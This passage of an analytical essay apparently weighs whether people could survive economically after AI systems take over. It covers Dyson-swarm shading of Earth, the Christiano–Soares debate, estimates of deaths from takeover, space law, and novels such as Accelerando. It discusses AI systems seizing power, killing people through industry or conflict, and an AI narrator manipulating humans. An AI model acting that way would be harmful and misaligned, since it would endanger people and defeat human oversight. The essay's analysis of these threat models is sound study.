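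How far it dropped would depend on how well the collectors kept out of one another's way. In this design their total area equals the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. If they never shaded one another, Earth would get no direct sunlight. But for collectors in random orbits, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the share of light they block as

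1 − e^(−A/4πR²),

where A is their total area and R is their distance from the Sun. With A equal to the sphere's area, they block 63%, and Earth keeps 37%. Three times the area would block 95%. The settlers would have enough material for that, since half of Mercury would cover the sphere with a sheet half a millimetre thick, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of each collector to be a film 500 times thinner.

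Earth wouldn't necessarily freeze if the collectors blocked its sunlight, because the energy they absorb eventually comes out again as heat. If the settlers used all their power near the Sun and the swarm gave off heat evenly in all directions, about as much energy would reach Earth as today, but nearly all of it would be infrared, which plants can't use. Opening a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through would then roughly double the energy reaching Earth. By a simple estimate that ignores changes in clouds and ice, that would warm Earth by nearly 50 degrees Celsius. To spare Earth, the settlers would have to let sunlight through and also direct their waste heat elsewhere.

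*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that a sphere of solar panels would have to extend beyond Earth's orbit to keep the panels cool enough to work and let life on Earth continue. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 degrees. People could therefore survive some designs, but the settlers would have to give up most of the Sun's output or find a different design.

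### How big the gap would have to be

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion covers only Earth's position at a single moment. Earth travels a full circle around the Sun each year. According to one forum calculation, a swarm would therefore have to keep a whole ring clear, or about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere. The arithmetic is right. Earth is 0.000085 radians wide as seen from the Sun, and the fraction of the sphere covered by a ring that wide is half that number, or 4.3 parts in 100,000. That is about 94,000 times the area of the gap needed at a single moment.

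But both figures treat the Sun as a point, when it is 109 times as wide as Earth. Light from the Sun's whole face reaches Earth through a narrowing cone, which is still about 860,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A gap there has to be that wide for people to see the whole Sun.

| What the swarm leaves open | Share of the sphere | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for Earth, Sun as a point | 4.5 in ten billion | $77 |
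| Ring for the whole year, Sun as a point | 4.3 in 100,000 | $7.2 million |
| Gap for Earth, full width of the Sun | 1.4 in 100,000 | $2.3 million |
| Ring for the whole year, full width of the Sun | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

Collectors on ordinary orbits couldn't keep a ring clear. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so each collector crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit. Collectors could instead turn edge-on while they are between Earth and the Sun. About 14 in a million would then be idle at any time. Most of the light they let through would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it.

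The amount of sunlight the settlers would have to give up to keep Earth lit therefore depends on the design, and a simple design could make it 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. That is still a very small share of the Sun's output, and a far smaller share of what the settlers could collect from billions of galaxies. But they would have to keep steering collectors out of the way. If they stopped, Earth would slowly go dark, even if no one had decided that it should.

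### Would a little concern be enough?

Leaving Earth alone would take so little of the settlers' resources that they might do it even if they cared about people only slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues this in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people choose to spend far more than that on wild animals, strangers and gods they don't believe in. He thinks minds usually end up with messy preferences, so it would be surprising if an AI system had no concern for the civilisation that made it.

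Soares replies that his post was about a system that is truly indifferent. He thinks making an AI system care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He finds it moderately likely that an AI system would care slightly about something rather like humans. But just as people who protect a forest might remove whatever they find ugly or cruel in it, such a system might build an improved version of humans, which he doesn't count as sparing us.

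Slight concern for Earth may also protect it less than it seems to. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum post about how many people would die, compares it to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is four galaxies, and settlers who care slightly about Earth may care more about those four galaxies. The post's author replies that by slight concern he means being willing to give up a billionth of everything, which is stronger than the shopper's concern for apples.

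The argument therefore depends on how the settlers weigh their goals. If they set aside some resources for each goal, even a minor concern for Earth could save it. If they choose whatever option scores highest across all their goals combined, a minor concern probably wouldn't be enough. People do some of both, and nobody knows which a future AI system would do.

Settlers that cared slightly about people could also save them without saving Earth, which would take less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep 8 billion bodies going. Earth receives about 200,000 times that much power from sunlight. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a system might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on computers. People in a shelter would live on gifts. On a spared Earth they could still farm,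 trade and employ one another, although the sunlight they depended on would be a gift.

The post puts the chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that this motive is enough to stop their industry from killing people at about 70%. The takeover itself would cause further deaths. Including those deaths, the post estimates that about half of all people would die if AI systems seized power, with a 25% chance that everyone would. These numbers are personal guesses on a subject the post calls very speculative, but they show that someone can accept Yudkowsky's arithmetic without sharing his near-certainty.

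### Paying for the sunlight

If the settlers wouldn't give people the sunlight, people might buy it. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault must value the biscuit at more than $77 and have no cheaper way of getting one. Likewise, any work that people did with Earth's sunlight would have to be worth more to the settlers than what the settlers could do with it themselves.

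People certainly couldn't pay today's energy prices for the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 170,000 trillion watts. If the settlers could turn a third of it into electricity and sell it at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would earn about 25,000 trillion dollars a year, more than 200 times the world's current annual output. Energy would be far cheaper once a swarm existed, but anything people could make with it would also sell for far less.

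Owning property would help much more than working. Suppose people's share of all wealth buys them an equal share of the Sun's light. In the earlier example, people started with 99% of all wealth and spent 3% of it each year, while AI systems saved everything. People's share wouldn't fall to 4.5 parts in ten billion until about year 870, or year 570 if they also paid AI managers 1% a year. So for centuries, people could be a negligible part of the economy and still afford the sunlight that reaches Earth.

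That works only if the settlers respect people's property and don't dilute it. But if they do respect property, people might not have to buy the sunlight at all, since they already have it. The outcome then depends on whether the settlers would gain more by taking the sunlight than by honouring people's claim to it.

### Earth comes first

The size of space would do little to protect people at first, because the settlers need chips, power, rockets and launch sites before they can mine Mercury, and all of these are on Earth. Christiano thinks the pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are much more likely to endanger people than a Dyson swarm is.

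Waste heat limits that growth. Nearly all the energy a factory or data centre uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose more heat only by getting warmer. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the planet or its star.

AI systems could reach the limit much sooner. People use about 18 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion from the Sun. Adding 1% to what Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.6 degrees, and adding 10% would warm it by about 6, not counting effects such as melting ice. The table shows how long it would take to reach these increases if all the energy people and machines used were extra heat.

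| Growth in energy use per year | Years until 0.6 degrees of warming | Years until 6 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420 | 650 |
| 20% | 23 | 36 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 6 | 9 |

This gives the settlers a reason to move their industry into space, where they can keep adding surfaces to radiate heat. But machines can work in places far too hot for wheat or people, so the settlers might not want to move until long after people needed them to.

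Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI systems' settlement of space by about a month rather than a year. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates a delay of less than a month and a loss of well under a billionth of everything the AI systems could eventually get, which would be trivial to a patient system that has already taken over.

A month's delay would matter more to an impatient system. If it valued everything 20% less for each year it had to wait, the delay would reduce the value of all it hoped for by about 1.8%. Competition has a similar effect. Suppose several groups of AI systems are racing to reach Mercury and each group's industry doubles every six months. A group that paused for a month to protect the oceans would end up 11% smaller than its rivals. It might lose the race, even though the groups would collectively lose almost nothing if they all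 paused. Christiano thinks conflict among AI systems is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligent system could build another, which might threaten the first. Christiano thinks an advanced civilisation could guard against this with much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right once the AI systems have spread through space, but people may be a serious threat to them while they are still new and weak.

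People also have the most to offer at the start, when they own the launch sites, run the mines and can do repairs that robots can't yet do. They would be wise to ask for lasting protection in return, such as a promise not to block Earth's sunlight. But the settlers would get the launch sites right away and have to keep that promise decades later, when they no longer needed anything from Earth. People would be safer asking for something they could hold from the beginning, such as ownership of some of the first solar collectors, provided they could also control them.

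### Trading over long distances

Settlers near Mercury would still be close enough for Earth to trade with, since radio signals would reach them in minutes and cargo in months. Trade with other stars would be much harder because they are so much farther away.

In a half-joking 1978 paper, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, the economist Paul Krugman showed that a merchant shipping goods to another star should calculate interest by the planets' clocks, not the ship's. The two differ because less time passes on a fast ship than on the planets. On a flight to Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light-years away, at 80% of the speed of light, 5.3 years pass on Earth and 3.2 on board. A merchant who borrowed money for the trip owes interest for 5.3 years, because the lender could have invested the money at home for that long. Krugman also argued that if people can own assets on both planets, competition will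 make interest rates the same on each.

Suppose the merchant's cargo is worth 1 million dollars and the buyer's payment, sent by radio, takes another 4.25 years to arrive. The cargo must then sell for about 1.6 million dollars to cover interest at 5%. In an economy where assets return 20% a year, it must sell for 5.7 million.

The energy needed to ship goods between stars would cost far more than the interest. Accelerating one kilogram to 80% of the speed of light takes at least 17 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost over $800 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and slowing it down at the destination takes more. Almost nothing that people make would be worth sending. A radio message needs far less energy, so information is probably the only thing worth trading between stars.

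People could offer the settlers new songs, stories and discoveries, but the settlers could take everything written before they left with them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, with different kinds of carbon atoms standing for ones and zeros, could store about all the data in the world. People could sell new work only if the settlers wanted it from them instead of making it themselves.

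Delay makes even that difficult. If someone 100 light-years away orders a song from Earth, it reaches her 200 years later. If she pays when it arrives, the singer's heirs get the money a century after that. At 5% interest, a payment that arrives 200 years after the singer sends the song must be about 17,000 times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same. And no court could make the buyer pay. Settlers who go farther away therefore compete less with people, but people can also earn less from them.

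### Who owns what is in space

Space law, like much property law, assumes that owners are people, companies or states. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space as territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities.

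The treaty doesn't settle whether someone who mines an asteroid owns the metal. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens and companies own and sell what they extract, while denying that this gives the country sovereignty over anything in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Critics argue that taking an asteroid apart amounts to appropriating it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put such resources under international management, but fewer than twenty states have joined it.

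These rules would suit the space settlers well. The American law covers any company organised under the law of a US state, so a company run entirely by an AI system, as in the draft Delaware bill, could probably own what it mined. People couldn't reserve the asteroid belt for themselves and charge rent, because Article II stops their governments from claiming it. Settlers could legally end up owning nearly everything they mined in the solar system, without people who lack rockets receiving any of it.

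Sunlight has even less protection, because nobody owns the light on its way to Earth. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to show due regard for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. A swarm of solar collectors that darkened Earth would surely cause such interference, but the treaty binds states, and AI settlers wouldn't be a state. A state could enforce the treaty against them only by stopping their launches or seizing what they had left on Earth.

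Governments would have some power at the start, because the settlers would need launch sites and, as long as officials could enforce the rules, a licence. A government could refuse the licence unless people received a permanent share in the first mines and collectors. Once a factory near Mercury could make all its own parts, withdrawing the licence would no longer stop it. People's claims would then last only if the settlers had their own reasons to uphold them, such as needing the same ownership records to settle disputes with one another.

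## Stories about people in an economy run by machines

Novelists have imagined economies run by machines in more detail than most economists have. A novelist decides what the machines want and who owns the factories, then shows how people live as a result. Readers can check each story against the four conditions for living by trade: there are gains from trade, the machines want what people offer, the price people get covers their cost of living, and the machines do better by trading with people than by taking what they have.

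### Factories that nobody can stop

In Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" (1955), a worldwide network of automatic factories has supplied people since the early days of a global war. The war ended after five years, but no survivor knows how to tell the factories it is over. Driverless trucks still bring food, clothes, razor blades and microscopes to a settlement near Kansas City. The settlers want to run the factories themselves, partly because the network has used up half a dozen basic minerals. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. They finally get a factory representative to visit by complaining that the milk is "pizzled", a word the network doesn't recognize.

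The representative tells them that the network will shut down only when its output duplicates what others produce. But the network controls all the equipment for making milk, and there are no cows left, so nobody else can produce any. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to keep people from going hungry. The shutdown should have depended on whether people could make their own milk if they had the equipment.

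Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)* (2018) describes the factories as too stupid to notice that supply exceeds demand. The settlers' problem is slightly different. They need most of each delivery, which is food, but they object to having no say in what the network makes or how much ore it digs up. They pay nothing for the goods, so the deliveries are gifts, although the network can't stop making them.

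The settlers do have something the factories need. The Pittsburgh and Detroit factories have both run short of tungsten, and the settlers collect a heap of it from surgical tools, switches and light bulbs. Both sides might have gained from swapping it for a dairy plant, but the fourth condition fails because the factories have no procedure for buying things and take whatever metal they find. The settlers instead leave the heap where the two factories' search areas overlap. The factories fight over it, recruit allies and cut off all deliveries to people. After just over a year of war the network seems dead. Then the settlers discover that a buried part of the Kansas City factory is firing out capsules that grow into new factories.

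Competent planners would have avoided this war. Suppose the heap contains a tonne of tungsten and each side loses half a tonne in wrecked carts and guns. Together they have lost as much as they were fighting over, and they would have done better to split it. They could also have given the settlements new goods in exchange for worn-out ones, since a broken light bulb still contains its tungsten. Dick's plot works because his machines follow rigid orders and can't bargain. People couldn't count on setting more capable AI systems against one another so easily.

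L Rudolf L, who wrote the essay on capital after AGI, imagines the end of a similar process in his story "A Disneyland Without Children". Visitors find a planet where industry is still running, although the beings who built it automated their work, then their authorities, and have since died out. The title is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a society full of economic miracles with nobody left to enjoy them. The planet has the closed machine economy described in Alexander's essay, with no customers left. The second condition failed first, when the machines no longer needed anything from their makers.

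One reader found it unrealistic that fairly simple robots ran the factories. Another comment was that technology must have stopped improving on this planet, or the industry would have spread into space. This is a weak point in the story's economics, because competition fierce enough to squeeze out the makers should also have rewarded any company that built better machines.

### Economies that people can't follow

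Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and beyond. People give AI systems companies so that the law will recognise the systems, much as the draft Delaware bill would allow. Companies then become self-aware and displace humanity. A new way of allocating resources, called Economics 2.0, makes capitalism obsolete, and machines take apart Mercury, Venus and Mars to build computers.

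Many of the remaining people live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere. A guide for new arrivals explains what to expect. Food, housing and monster trucks are free. Newcomers probably have no skills that anyone would pay for, though some guilds and cooperatives offer training. The society there is richer than any they have heard of, but it is a backwater compared with its neighbours. To take part in Economics 2.0, they would need "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

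*Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) quotes a character who says the surgery replaces a person's stream of consciousness with a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. The same character says that a human can no more retrain for this economy than become a seagull.

Call to Reason's blog review *A Book* asks why Economics 2.0 should be beyond human understanding when people can make sense of complex finance with enough effort. But people may not need to understand it. A pensioner can own shares in a company whose trading she can't follow, and someone on Saturn could hand her savings to a manager who takes part in Economics 2.0. The guide warns against contracts with such entities, in the same list as buying bridges from strangers. The saver can't check what the manager does, which is also Beren's worry about AI managers and human shareholders.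 Stross gives a good reason why people can't earn wages in Economics 2.0, but a weaker reason why they couldn't own part of it.

Marszalski also writes that energy and computing power are no longer scarce in the novel, but the plot suggests otherwise, since the machines take Venus apart to get more of them. The machines are so short of matter that the fourth condition fails for whole planets. At first they leave a belt open in their swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight reaches the planets. About four decades later, a larger swarm darkens Earth's sky and the plants begin to starve, much as in the previous section's calculations.

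In one episode, the family's starship reaches an alien network where companies have outlived their creators and use conscious minds as money. These companies would value a human highly, so the second condition holds in a sense, but they would spend her as money rather than buy anything from her.

Ted Chiang imagines a gentler form of irrelevance in "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000), later reprinted as "The Evolution of Human Science". The superior minds in his story are "metahumans" rather than AI systems, and their parents chose gene therapy for them before birth. They share their findings through a direct link between brains. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, which has received no original research from humans for 25 years. Human scientists instead decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart and try to work out what a huge collider under the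 Gobi Desert is for.

The metahumans don't need this work, so the second condition fails. Like the barber and the baker, the human scientists work for other humans, who may find their research useful. The editorial suggests that human researchers could discover uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that gradually raises adults to the metahuman level.

People in Chiang's story can keep doing science because nobody takes what they need. Some of them compare human science to Native Americans researching bronze when they could buy European steel. But according to the editorial, humans and metahumans don't compete in an "economy of abundance". Chiang assumes one of Korinek's exceptions, that the metahumans never want the land or energy people use. He doesn't explain why this would be true of beings who build colliders.

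### Living on goodwill

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, enormously capable AI systems called Minds run the Culture's starships and artificial worlds. There is no money, and anyone can have almost any object they want. People play games, travel, throw parties, study whatever interests them, and work only if they enjoy it.

Nearly all the people in these worlds are economically irrelevant by the definitions used here. If everyone left one world, its Mind might miss the company, but it would still have everything it needed. The conditions for trade hardly matter, because the Minds support people without asking for payment. The arrangement lasts because the Minds like people and are powerful enough to protect them.

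Banks avoids the problem of indifferent AI systems by removing them from the story. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI built without any of its makers' culture leaves the physical universe almost at once. The AIs that stay, called Minds, have all inherited some of their makers' tastes. AI systems that wanted only to settle more of space would have no reason to leave.

A few people in the Culture are still useful to the Minds because their hunches about events are almost always right. *Consider Phlebas* (1987) mentions 30 or 40 of them among more than 18 trillion people. That is about one in half a trillion, so Earth's 8 billion people would probably include none.

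| Work | What the machines want | What people can offer | Who holds the property | Conditions for trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autofac" | To supply people and collect materials | Scrap metal | The factories, in practice | There are gains from trade, but the factories take what they find |
| "A Disneyland Without Children" | To keep producing | Nothing the machines still need | The machines | The machines don't want what people offer |
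| *Accelerando* | Matter and energy for computing | Almost no useful work | Mostly self-aware companies | Human work isn't wanted, and taking beats trading |
| "Catching Crumbs from the Table" | Knowledge (the superior minds are metahumans) | Research that interests other people | Unclear, but people seem secure | Metahumans don't need human work, and people serve one another |
| Culture novels | Interesting lives for themselves and for people | Company, and very rarely a good hunch | Nobody formally, but the Minds control nearly everything | Trade is unnecessary, because people live on gifts |

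### What the stories add to the models

Stross moves forward about a decade per chapter, whereas an economic model usually compares an economy before and after automation. This lets the reader see people's position change while their living conditions stay much the same. At the start, the inventor Manfred gives his ideas away and hardly uses money, because grateful companies and groups provide his hotel suite, clothes and travel. He is economically relevant because they would lose something if he stopped inventing. Two generations later, the refugees on Saturn also get free food and housing, but they have nothing to give in return.

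Readers of "A Disneyland Without Children" find the transition to a machine-run economy hardest to believe. One reader uses the story to explain the danger to people on the political left who doubt that AI could be powerful. Some of them answer that nobody could automate the authorities. The reader thinks they would be more convinced if the story showed companies using early machines even though they worked badly.

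Authors also have to invent laws, and some of these raise questions that the models leave out. In *Accelerando*, a woman sends a copy of her mind to another star. The original stays behind, has a son and goes bankrupt. When the copy returns after 28 years, the son sues her for child support, since the law makes copies responsible for one another's debts. Without this rule, people could escape their creditors by dying temporarily. Interest is charged for the time that passes at home, as Krugman's theory of interstellar trade requires. AI systems that can copy themselves would need similar rules before anyone could safely lend to them.

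In L Rudolf L's scenario of the years up to 2040, the Chinese Communist Party promises in law, after a power struggle, that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese people, free to have children. One reader thought people should ask their governments for such promises now, while they are easier to get. The reader also expected well-behaved AI systems to enforce a constitution more faithfully than most presidents would, but systems with their own goals might not enforce it at all.

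The stories also show that people can dislike an arrangement that keeps them fed. One of Dick's settlers shouts at the factory's representative that they aren't children and can run their own lives. After the deliveries have stopped and the settlement is falling apart, another wonders whether this was what they wanted. In Chiang's story, parents of a metahuman child must either let her join a culture that will make her incomprehensible to them or deprive her of it while she grows up. Almost no one chooses the therapy any more. The editorial ends by reminding its readers that humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible, though that doesn't give anyone a reason to hire humans now.

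### Why stories are weak evidence

A story needs characters with something to do, so it tends to give people more influence than they would probably have. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), three men use a heap of scrap to bring down a planet's factories. In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends a human to compete in the game that decides who rules a hostile empire. One of the Culture's AI Minds could presumably play better, but the empire probably wouldn't let it enter, and the novel would lose its hero. In L Rudolf L's story, none of the planet's inhabitants are left, so he has to bring in visitors to see it.

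A forum post, *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, recommends Charles Stross's novel as a picture of a world in which many AI systems become more powerful over several decades. According to the post, Stross had no political outcome to promote, but he needed a story people could understand. The post also expresses doubt that humans would survive as well as they do in the novel.

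In a comment signed with his name, Stross replied that they don't. The narrator is an AI that looks like a cat because this makes people easier to manipulate. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the survivors in the last one are simulations that the AI runs for its own reasons. The post's author had missed this or forgotten it. A reader who spends hundreds of pages with a family and its lawsuits can easily conclude that people did fairly well.

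Open conflict also makes a better plot than slow loss. A novelist can write a chapter about two factories fighting over tungsten more easily than one about forty years of rising property tax or a board issuing too many shares. Another commenter on the post describes Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which most superintelligences ignore lesser beings, who live in parts of the galaxy where such minds can't survive, but the plot is about one that enjoys tormenting them. Someone who learned about AI from novels would probably worry too much about cruelty and not enough about land prices.

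Adding detail to a story about the future should make it seem less likely, but vivid detail can have the opposite effect. If a story depends on ten independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

A story may also rely on an economic assumption that the reader hardly notices. In the last part of *Accelerando*, people live around dim stars that the machines have left alone. A commenter on the forum post recalls that this is because the machine economy changes too fast for a journey to another star to pay off. The commenter doesn't believe the explanation, since an investor needn't wait for the final profit. Someone who plants oaks that take a hundred years to grow can sell the young wood after ten years to a buyer who plans to resell it ten years later. Claims on a distant star could be sold the same way. Even without such a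 market, the refuge lasts only if no group ever prefers a poor star of its own to a crowded rich one, because one such group could send out machines that copy themselves.

Agreement between a story and an essay is also weak evidence. L Rudolf L wrote both "A Disneyland Without Children" and an essay on how people could lose power after AGI, so neither independently confirms the other. Many people in the online debate grew up reading Stross and Vinge, and may find an argument convincing partly because they first read it in a novel.
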